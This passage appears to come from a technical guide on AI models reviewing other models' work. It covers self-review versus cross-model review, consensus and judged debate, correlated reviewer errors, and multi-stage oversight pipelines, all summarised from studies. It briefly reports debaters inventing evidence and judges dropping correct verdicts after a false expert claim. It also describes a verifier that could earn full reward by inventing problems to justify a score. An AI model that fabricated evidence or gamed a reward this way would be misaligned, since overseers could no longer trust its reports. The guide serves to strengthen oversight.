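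On average, gains were largest when the reviewer came from a different model family from the solver and smallest when a model reviewed its own answers. Every reviewer saw only the problem and the answer, so even a model reviewing its own work did so in a fresh session. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

Reasoning models gain little from reviewing themselves, perhaps partly because they have already checked their work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The choice of solvers may also contribute. For a strong reviewer, the solvers in other families include many weaker models, which leave more errors to remove, and those errors may be easier to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini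 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked difficult mathematics, and all three found errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. As a reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors in the stronger models' answers. Switching to a weaker reviewer could therefore lose more than it gains.

### All three reviewers on the same work

Song (2026) compared all three kinds of reviewer in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts). In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Song then ran 900 reviews in ten set-ups.

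The table shows the set-ups in which the review prompt contained only the artifact. Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors found. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, original conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
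| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

None of the other F1 scores differs significantly from that of the fresh session. The fresh session scored 1.5 points higher than the original conversation, a correction to Song's *Cross-Context Review* (March 2026), which found a clear advantage for fresh sessions. That finding came from the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the original conversation 25.7%. In the second run, the original conversation scored higher, by 28.6% to 25.0%.

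Song left out the third run in the original conversation. The script that wrote its result files already contained 92% of the problem descriptions word for word, so they may not be genuine model output. With that run included, the fresh session's advantage would have been statistically significant in the corrected March report. The fresh session still did better than a second round of review in the original conversation.

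This is a weak test of self-attribution bias. The model had not made the planted errors in the conversation where it reviewed them. If the sessions followed the written protocol, the faulty version also arrived in a user's message, and Khullar and colleagues found that models were most critical of work presented that way. The original conversation may also have contained the correct version for comparison.

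The difference was clearer when two reviews were combined. In the first run, two fresh sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7%). One fresh Claude session and one GPT-5.4 review found 85 (56.7%), a statistically significant gain. But a single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as the two Claude sessions combined. On the 29 artifacts with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, but the difference was not statistically significant. The mixed pair may have done well because GPT-5.4 was better at this task rather than because the reviewers were different.

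The two models also missed many of the same errors. In the first run, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their detections had been independent, they would have found about 96 between them, instead of 85. Some errors are hard for every reviewer, so the shortfall doesn't prove that the models share a weakness, but it does show that the second model was not an independent check. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

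The best reviewer may depend on the kind of work. On tutorials, all six set-ups with a different model scored higher than all four with the same model. On code, the fresh Claude session had the highest F1, 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for the better of GPT-5.4's two set-ups. Song did not test these differences for significance.

Song discloses several other problems with the data:

- The records of Claude's reviews are transcriptions without the raw output, so nobody can verify them.
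- Fourteen calls to other models failed, and Song excluded them.
- GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files, and Song has no record of which files were within its reach. None of its reviews mentions the answer key.
- The scoring program looked for Korean keywords, although 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews in the first run were in English. It may have missed some of Claude's correct findings, which would exaggerate the benefit of adding GPT-5.4.
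- The first run was among the most favourable. Over all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

### Which separation to pay for

The evidence for reviewing work in a fresh session is strongest when a model must decide whether to accept something it has just done, where the AUROC results support it directly. The server has to process the work again instead of reusing its earlier computation, but the extra processing is small. There is no good evidence yet that a fresh session finds more errors in a long document or program, but it is still the safer default if the prompt includes the requirements the work has to meet.

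A different model is worth using as the reviewer when the author is likely to repeat its own mistake. It should come from another family and be at least as capable as the author on that kind of work. If there are several reviewers, they should work separately, because agents that read each other's answers can pass on errors. Before choosing a reviewer, the developer should test it on the author's real output, in the exact format the loop will use.

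The billing function from the previous section, which treats a month as a number of days, shows the limits of all three reviewers. A fresh session may well accept it, because the model may make the same assumption again. Another model may make it too, since the assumption is common among programmers. The harness can ask either reviewer for something easier to check than an opinion, such as three dates on which the function might skip a month. Running the function on those dates then shows whether the reviewer was right.

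## Reading the transcript of a debate between models

A harness can let reviewers read and answer each other, so that discussion might expose mistakes each would miss alone. Researchers call this debate, but they use the word for two quite different procedures.

In a consensus debate, several agents first answer the same question independently. Each agent then receives the question again, along with its own answer and the other agents' answers and reasoning, and writes an updated answer. After a few rounds, the harness takes a majority vote.

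In a judged debate, two opponents argue for different answers, and a judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such debates in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute.

In a consensus debate, every other agent receives a wrong first answer at the start of the next round, so they all make their next attempts with the error in context. In a judged debate with assigned sides, one debater has to argue for a wrong answer, so the judge always reads a flawed case. The judge's only protection is the other debater's reply, which is added to the context but does not remove the flawed case.

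### When an agent changes its answer

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied consensus debates among three copies of the same model. They used three open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) and 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety, of which 1,700 had a reference answer. In a control condition called reflection, the agents went through the same number of rounds but saw only their own previous answers, so any difference between the two conditions comes from reading what the other agents wrote.

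To find out when agents switched answers, the researchers took responses in which an agent had switched to a new answer. They gave the agent the same messages again, but made it answer before writing any reasoning. On Qwen3.5-9B, this forced answer already matched the new one in 65.4% of switches made during debate and 22.3% of those made during reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma.

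A good argument can convince an agent at once, so switching answers early in a debate is not necessarily a mistake. But the reasons the agent writes after such a switch are poor evidence that it checked anything.

Two further tests on Qwen are harder to interpret. Replacing the missing reasoning with neutral filler left the gap between debate and reflection about as wide as before. Replacing it with the model's reasoning about an unrelated question shrank the gap from 43 points to less than 5, but mostly because the reflection figure rose to 48.0%.

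Batra and colleagues also tested the answers and reasoning in the other agents' messages separately. On Qwen, seeing only the final answers multiplied the odds of an agent choosing another agent's answer over its own by about 1.8 (e^0.59). Seeing only the reasoning multiplied the odds by about 3.7 (e^1.31). The agents were therefore responding to more than the number of votes, and a wrong answer should spread more easily with an argument than without one.

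Another agent also had more influence on all three models when the researchers described it as having a strong record on similar questions rather than a poor one. Calling it a professor rather than a member of the public had a smaller effect, and almost none on Llama. The same text had more influence when the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier answer, which resembles self-attribution bias.

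### More agreement, but hardly more accuracy

With Qwen, the majority vote was 88.0% accurate on the agents' first answers and 89.2% accurate after three rounds of the debate. Gemma also gained 1.2 points, and Llama gained 0.5, which could be chance. These figures cover multiple-choice questions on which every agent gave a readable answer. Without that restriction, the gain looks like about three points, because unreadable answers were counted as wrong and were most common in the first round.

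On all three models, the three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection. The share of questions where this happened rose from 6.6% to 9.8% on Qwen, from 11.8% to 19.2% on Llama, and by 3.6 points on Gemma.

Accuracy can rise slightly while this happens, because a 2–1 vote for a wrong answer is already an error, and making it 3–0 doesn't add another. But the change removes the dissenting vote that could have warned of the error. After debate, Qwen's majority was wrong on 10.8% of the questions, including 9.8% where the vote was unanimous, so about nine in ten of its wrong decisions had no dissenting vote.

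Longer debates made the agents agree even more. On questions where they initially disagreed, 94% to 99% of the groups were unanimous after twelve rounds, compared with about 36% in reflection.

### Counting the independent voters

Agreement among agents is worth less when they tend to be right and wrong together. Score each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between any two votes. If a single vote has variance σ², the average of n votes has variance

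σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would be as reliable as the n correlated ones, the effective number of independent voters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three agents count as 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If their errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and they count as three voters. If ρ is 0.25, they count as two, and if it is 0.9, they count as 3/2.8, or 1.07. Adding agents hardly helps when the correlation is that high, since ten of them would count as 10/9.1, or 1.10.

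Batra and colleagues found that, on questions where the agents initially disagreed, three debating agents counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three agents in reflection.

The reflection figures make the agents look somewhat better than they are, because choosing questions on which they disagreed leaves out those that all three found easy or impossible. Over all the questions with reference answers, three reflecting agents counted as only 1.27 to 1.62 voters after three rounds, while debating agents counted as 1.07 in every model. Copies of one model share many errors before they debate, and debating removes most of their remaining independence.

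When the value is near 1, a reader learns almost nothing from the third agent's agreement beyond what the first agent's answer already showed. The debate may still have succeeded, since three agents who all find the right answer through discussion are also perfectly correlated.

### Why a vote is hard to beat

If the agents vote before they talk, their separate errors can still cancel out. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with debate, using five agents and seven sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy when every agent could read all the others' responses.

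| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Debate usually beat a single agent, which made it look promising, but most of that gain came from having five answers to vote on.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent treats the answers it reads as extra evidence. Suppose an agent's belief is an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads an answer from an agent with the same belief and adds a ball for that answer. With probability 0.6 the answer is right, and the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 7/11. With probability 0.4 the answer is wrong, and that belief falls to 6/11. The average is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6, the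 same as before. A process whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale.

In this model, debate pulls the agents together without moving them towards the truth on average. That makes a later vote less useful, because the vote corrects errors only if the agents disagree. The model assumes that right and wrong answers persuade equally well, but whether they do is the main question about debate. The experiments suggest that this assumption was close to true for the language models tested, since the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round.

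Choi and colleagues gave the procedure access to the solutions and kept every correct answer once an agent had found it, which raised Qwen's average to about 83%. Nobody has the solutions in practice, so they also tried letting an agent keep its answer if it matched the previous majority. This reached about 76%, which was better than ordinary debate but no better than the plain vote.

### Majority pressure and shared mistakes

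In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B, and ran two rounds of debate. All ten groups did worse after debate than with a vote on their first answers on common-sense questions, and seven did worse on general knowledge. The accuracy of a group with two Llama agents and one Mistral agent fell from 51.8% to 43.6%, although the stronger model had the majority.

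Many of these differences could be due to chance, but Wynn and colleagues also looked at individual answers and found that agents often switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading the others' reasoning. The debate prompt may have encouraged this, because it included an instruction to use that reasoning "as additional advice".

A better test of majority pressure starts with groups whose first majority was wrong and compares their outcomes with and without communication. In the experiment by Batra and colleagues, such groups ended unanimous on the same wrong answer in 76% of cases after debate, on both Qwen and Llama. Without communication, this still happened in 54% of cases on Qwen and 43% on Llama, because some questions mislead a model every time. The increase after debate comes from what the agents read.

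Majority pressure also leads groups to right answers. Of the groups that began with a 2–1 split and became unanimous, 73% to 83% settled on the majority's answer. For Qwen, the share was 76% whether the group ended up right or wrong.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles in which each character always tells the truth, always lies, or may do either. Agents that began in a correct majority about a character stayed correct more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves 34.4% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5 mini and 3.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wu and colleagues attribute these low correction rates to majority pressure. But these agents had started with the wrong answer themselves, often on hard puzzles, and the experiment does not show how many would have found the mistake alone.

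A debate can also fail when no agent has the right answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced each other's wrong assumptions. In another 17, the right answer had come up, but the final step that combined the answers missed it. In the other 18, either an agent with the right answer gave in to the group or the discussion lost focus. Debate may not have caused all of the 65 failures, since a vote would also give the wrong answer if the agents shared a wrong assumption from the start. The 17 are more useful to somebody reading a transcript, because the right answer appears in it.

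### When discussion helps

Groups solved 17.3% of the four-character logic puzzles before debate and 69.3% after it. For eight-character puzzles, the share rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. Individual agents also improved, so the gains cannot come only from combining answers better.

The procedure differed from an ordinary consensus debate, though. The agents discussed one character at a time and reconsidered only that character's role, which forced them to work through the puzzle in small steps. A stronger model, such as GPT-5, could break ties. The study had no reflection condition, so it doesn't show how much each agent would have gained by working through the steps alone. The puzzles also suit debate, because an agent can check a proposed role against the characters' statements. Groups did better when their first answers were more accurate and when they began without a clear majority.

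Li and colleagues found the clearest benefits on reasoning tasks. With Qwen2.5-14B, consensus debate raised accuracy on contest mathematics from 79.8% to 84.2%, but a vote over five answers reached 82.8%. Averaged over seven sets of text questions, debate scored between 0.2 points lower and 1.3 points higher than that vote, depending on the model. They also report a rise from 40.2% to 54.2% on visual puzzles, but the second figure is probably a typo for 45.2%, which is the value that matches the average they publish for the same row.

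Different instructions may help agents share what they know. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of models to find errors in answers by GPT-4. In their collaborative version, each agent supplied evidence the other had missed, looked for weaknesses in its own claims and supported them with quotations, which a program checked word for word. A judge then decided. The harness skipped the discussion if the agents' first answers agreed.

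With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, this version of debate had an F2 score of 83.5 over ten runs, compared with 81.0 for the better model alone and 82.1 for ordinary consensus debate. F2 combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight, so a model that flags nearly everything can score well. The gain shrank when one model was much weaker than the other. Still, this version beat voting and repeated answers from a single model with the same number of model calls, so extra computation does not explain its advantage.

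### Opponents before a judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes mixed results from early experiments on judged debate. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. That same year, Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when a weaker model judge could see everything. The debaters in the first study could give the judge new facts, whereas those in the second could only help it reason about facts it already had, which is closer to reviewing a finished answer.

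Elasky and colleagues tested that harder case with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of the same model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. The score rose mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the score did not change. The judges in those pairings also checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. It is plausible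 that the benefit depends on the critic's ability, but five pairings are too few to establish this.

Almost all the benefit came from one independent criticism. Removing the later rounds, in which the proposer and critic replied to each other, made no measurable difference.

People may gain more than models from reading both sides of a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological topics. Human judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so they started below chance and finished not far above it. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer.

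Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also let panels of model judges discuss the debate. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in mixed panels.

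Models can be better judges than people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved people's judgments of claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, but that model judges playing the part of particular people were more accurate, at 78.5% compared with 70.1% for people.

Competition can also make the transcript worse. In the error-finding task, Chen and colleagues assigned opposite positions to the two models, so one had to argue that an answer contained no mistake even when there was one. The debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. With GPT-4o-mini as judge and DeepSeek-R1 as its opponent, the score fell to 24.9, from 82.2 for GPT-4o-mini alone.

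### Whether a rebuttal undoes the damage

A judge that reads a flawed argument and then a good reply might still lean towards the flawed side. Earlier experiments suggest this, since labelling a draft as wrong usually removed only part of its influence. A rebuttal might remove more because, unlike a label, it can explain the error.

Flawed arguments sway model judges when nobody rebuts them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models on questions with images. Attaching a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made judges reject it about 13 percentage points less often on average. A judge accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" once they came with an explanation, but only 10% when the added text didn't support the answer. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected wrong answers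 more often when an explanation was attached.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closer to testing a rebuttal. They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a weakness in human judgment, using logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length or repeated early framing. Each of 369 people read one debate and judged who was guilty. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

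This shows that a judge can still fall for such tricks when an opponent is present. It does not show that a flawed argument still persuades a judge after being rebutted, because Liu and colleagues left the opponent's turns unchanged. The opponent was answering the original argument, so nobody pointed out the planted fallacy. The shift for fallacies alone was 7.1 points, which could have been due to chance. The researchers had also discarded manipulations that failed to move any of six model judges, which probably makes the effect larger than usual.

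Only 30% of the readers who saw a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side. Those readers chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This hints that exposing a flaw helps, although careful readers may simply be better at both spotting manipulation and judging debates.

The judges were also more accurate when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first (63% compared with 41%). An early argument might anchor everything that follows, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests from a few cases of models debating how to grade answers. But each story in the detective study had a fixed speaking order, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

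No published experiment appears to have directly tested how well a rebuttal undoes a flawed argument's effect on judges. A test would need the same set of cases in four kinds of transcript: one with the flawed argument, one with a specific, correct rebuttal, one with both, and one with neither. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time with neither, 55% with the flawed argument alone, and 65% with both. The rebuttal has then recovered two-thirds of the lost accuracy. The transcript with only the rebuttal would show whether deleting the flawed argument recovers the rest.

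### What to check before trusting agreement

Suppose three copies of a model review the faulty billing function. At first, two approve it, and the third objects that a customer billed on 31 January will next be billed in March. In the next round, the third copy reads that the tests cover ordinary months and withdraws its objection, so the transcript ends with three approvals.

The first answers are the place to start because they are the only ones the agents gave before reading each other's. Here they split 2–1, and the agents' later unanimous agreement added no independent approval. A harness should save the first answers separately, since a summary of the final round would leave out the objection.

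A reader can next look at what made the agent change its answer. A new, checkable fact, such as a test result or a passage in the specification, is a good reason. A fluent explanation is a weak one, because the agent may have settled on its new answer before writing it. Here, the reply about ordinary months did not address the objection. Running the function on 31 January would settle the matter.

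Even if the first answers agree, their value as evidence depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes. The harness builder can estimate the correlation between the agents' errors from their first answers on earlier tasks of similar difficulty with known results, and use it to calculate the effective number of voters.

The reader of a judged debate should check that each rebuttal answers the claim the other side made and that quotations match their source. The harness can also run a model judge again with the speakers in the opposite order. If the verdict changes, it depended on the order, and the case needs a test or another reviewer who has not read the debate.

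## Arranging several rounds of oversight

In many systems, one model criticises a piece of work, a second model or a person reviews the criticism, and the final verdict becomes an approval or a training example. Each reviewer sees an earlier judgment before making a new one, much as a model in a self-correction loop sees its failed draft before trying again. The reviewer may then repeat an earlier mistake instead of catching it.

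### What each stage sees

Suppose a company puts the faulty billing function, which treats a month as a number of days, through such a pipeline. The table shows a common arrangement.

| Stage | What it produces | What it receives from earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer (a model) | A list of problems | The code only |
| Second reviewer (another model) | "Confirmed" or "rejected" for each problem | The code, and the first reviewer's list and reasons |
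| Engineer | Approval or refusal | The code, and a summary of both verdicts |
| Training set | An example labelled good or bad | The code and the engineer's decision |

If the first reviewer overlooks the customer billed on 31 January, the second reviewer has to judge a list that doesn't point to the fault. The engineer reads that two models found no serious problem and approves the function. All three approvals then reflect the same oversight, and the next model learns from the training example that such code is correct.

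### How often two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

To allow for shared misses, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. If both miss errors at the same rate m, each score has variance m(1 − m), and the covariance of the two scores is P(both miss) − m². The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the variance, so

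P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.3, this is 0.09 + 0.21ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 0% |

The correlation between real reviewers' misses can be well above zero. In the first run of Song's comparison of reviewers, 65 of the 150 planted errors were missed by both the fresh Claude session and GPT-5.4. The correlation between their misses works out to 0.31, even though neither model saw the other's review.

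Differences in difficulty alone can make reviewers' misses correlate. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each reviewer misses 30% overall, but both miss the same error 13% of the time, rather than the 9% expected if all errors were equally difficult, because their misses are concentrated among the hard errors.

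### When a later stage sees an earlier verdict

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) describes a small pilot that resembles the billing pipeline. One Claude Opus 4.6 session reviewed three artifacts and reported 15 problems. A second session saw each problem with the reasons given for it and had to confirm or reject it, and a third made the final decision. The second session confirmed all 15 problems, and the third accepted them. The pipeline's F1 was therefore 0.329, the same as for the first review alone. Each artifact contained five planted errors, so that score implies that only about five of the 15 reports were right and the later sessions should have rejected about ten.

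One author ran this test on three artifacts, with no comparison group of reviewers who judged the same code without seeing the reports. The test therefore can't show whether the earlier conclusions caused the agreement or whether Claude would have made the same false reports anyway.

A much larger experiment did change only the earlier verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that judged whether an agent had completed its task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge first ruled three times without outside opinion, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with a note saying that a domain expert had already reached the opposite conclusion.

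The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average over five datasets was 18%. Some of those verdicts might have changed on a rerun anyway, but the transcripts show how the note worked. In one, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then deferred to the expert and failed the run. In 67% of the harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated as before, reached the right conclusion, and then abandoned it. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too early.

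If reading an earlier approval lowers a reviewer's detection rate by 18%, a second reviewer that would have caught 70% of errors catches only 57%. If the first reviewer also catches 70%, both reviewers miss 12.8% of errors instead of 9%, even if their misses are otherwise independent.

The wording of the note mattered a great deal. In a separate test, the judge had to mark which kinds of error a failed run contained. A claim that the run contained a particular error changed the judge's answers far more than a request to check for one. Naming a source without making a claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. Claims had the largest effect when attributed to a domain expert and the smallest when attributed to another model, though even then the effect was substantial.

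An earlier score can have a similar effect even without an argument. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. Scores fell by about 0.05 points for code review and roughly 0.3 points for the other kinds of text.

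In a self-correction loop, a draft that failed once may fail again after a good revision because the old score is still in the context. It may be reasonable for a model to treat a low score as evidence, since earlier scores are usually informative, but its later judgment is then no longer independent of the first.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used real marketing messages with human labels. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of an older classifier's mistakes when it judged the messages without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included that wrong label.

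### Evidence that gives the verdict away

Deleting the verdict from the prompt is not always enough. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited a pipeline that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. A detector gives each transaction a risk score, one agent gathers evidence, another retrieves regulations, and a language model judges the case. A check then tests the verdict against the cited regulations, and a fixed rule can flag the case whatever the verdict.

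The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, followed the score. It flagged no cases when the prompt showed a score of 0.1 or 0.3, gave a flag in 15% of its judgments at 0.5, and flagged every case at 0.7 and above. This was partly reasonable, because the transaction data consisted of anonymous features that a language model can't interpret. But in a separate set of cases with readable facts, when the score contradicted those facts, the judge still followed the score in 96% of calls, compared with 16% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

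Chaughule and colleagues then hid the score. Llama 3.1 8B now flagged everything, so it had no useful judgment to protect from the score. Qwen2.5 14B did discriminate between cases, but its decisions still varied with the hidden score. Among transactions known to be lawful, it flagged 72% of those with a high score and 37% of those with a low one. The agent that gathered the evidence had seen the score and had investigated high-scoring cases differently. Simple traces of its work, such as the number of wallets it looked up and the number of tool errors, predicted whether the hidden score was high or low with an AUROC of 0.80.

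So the people who build a pipeline have to withhold the verdict from the agent that gathers the evidence as well as from the judge. In the billing example, an agent that knows the first reviewer approved the function might test it on only a few ordinary dates. The second reviewer would then get one-sided evidence, even without seeing the first verdict.

### What another round adds

A harness can also send the work back for a second review. Song (2026) tested this in *More Rounds, More Noise* with Claude Opus 4.6, on the same 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors as the comparison above. The table gives averages per artifact.

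| Review | Planted errors found | False reports | Repeated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review in a fresh session | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 |
| A second round that sees the first round's questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 |
| A second round that also sees the author's answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 |
| Two separate fresh reviews, pooled | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 |

With questions and answers, the second round raised recall from 53% to 61%, but it also raised false reports by 62%, adding nearly nine for every additional planted error it found. F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303.

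Song attributes the false reports to pressure on the reviewer, which invents errors when asked for new ones after finding the obvious ones. The last row of the table is evidence against this as the main explanation. Pooling two reviews from separate sessions produced the most false reports of all, even though nothing in the second session showed that there had been a first. A simpler explanation is that each review brings its own false reports, and keeping every report from both almost doubles them. Song's scoring also counts repeats as mistakes, though a harness could merge them. Even without the repeats, the share of reports that were right falls from 34% for one review to 26% with questions and answers and 24% for the pooled pair.

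The author's answers can also distract the reviewer in the second round. In an early trial, three of the four new reports on one artifact criticised the answers instead of the artifact. Telling the reviewer not to criticise the answers reduced false reports only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact.

These are again small studies by a single author, with one model and one set of artifacts. Any real error that Song had not planted would count as a false report, although Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and found no such errors.

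Filtering the reviews' findings worked better than pooling them. When Song ran three fresh reviews in parallel and kept only the findings that at least two of them reported, F1 was 0.393. That is clearly better than the second round but only slightly better than a single review, and Song did not test the difference from a single review.

Some pipelines repeat the check for a different purpose, to be sure of a solution before accepting it. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for olympiad mathematics in which a model solves a problem, a verifier reports the faults in the solution, and the model revises it. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times.

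If the verifier misses a fatal error 30% of the time and its misses are independent, the error survives five checks only 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. But if the verifier can never detect one fatal error in ten, repeating the check can't bring the share that survive below 10%. Requiring five passes in a row also blocks sound solutions. A verifier that wrongly rejects a sound solution 10% of the time will pass it all five times only 59% of the time, and each wrong rejection sends good work back for a revision that may damage it.

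### Training a critic on another model's judgment

A bad verdict affects one piece of work in an approval pipeline, but can shape every later review when used in training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) explains one way this can go wrong with a verifier trained to predict the scores that experts gave to proofs. The verifier could earn the full reward by predicting the right score while inventing the problems that supposedly justified it. The developers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and used its feedback to train the verifier.

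A verifier's verdict can contradict its written feedback. In one example from *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), an untrained verifier correctly marked a counting problem as wrong, but its feedback concluded that "the final answer is actually correct." A loop that passed on this feedback would encourage the model to keep its mistake.

The second model can check the proof to catch problems that the review invented. Problems that the review missed are harder to catch, because nothing in the review points to them. If experts have scored the proof, their score reveals the omission. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also gives its checking model the experts' list of errors and tells it to compare the review with that list instead of grading the proof again, which is sensible when the list is reliable.

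Without expert labels, the checking model has to form its own judgment. *ScalePRM* (2025) prompts it to consider how it would verify each step "without referring to the original verification". But the original verification is still in its context, and instructions to disregard something in the context have worked unevenly elsewhere. A safer design would have the model check the proof in one session, without the original verification, and compare the two reviews in another.

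The benefit of further levels of criticism is unclear. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions, criticise pairs of answers, criticise pairs of criticisms, and so on. On difficult mathematics questions, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% after one level of criticism, then only to 35.2% and 35.9% after the next two.

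Splitting the results by what the critic received makes the reason clearer. Qwen's first-level critic was right 98.4% of the time when both answers were right, 55.5% when only one was, and 1.1% when both were wrong. Questions that produce two wrong answers are harder, so copying is not the only possible cause. But a critic like this mostly repeats what the two answers agree on, and using its verdicts as training data would reinforce the errors they shared.

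### People at the end of the chain

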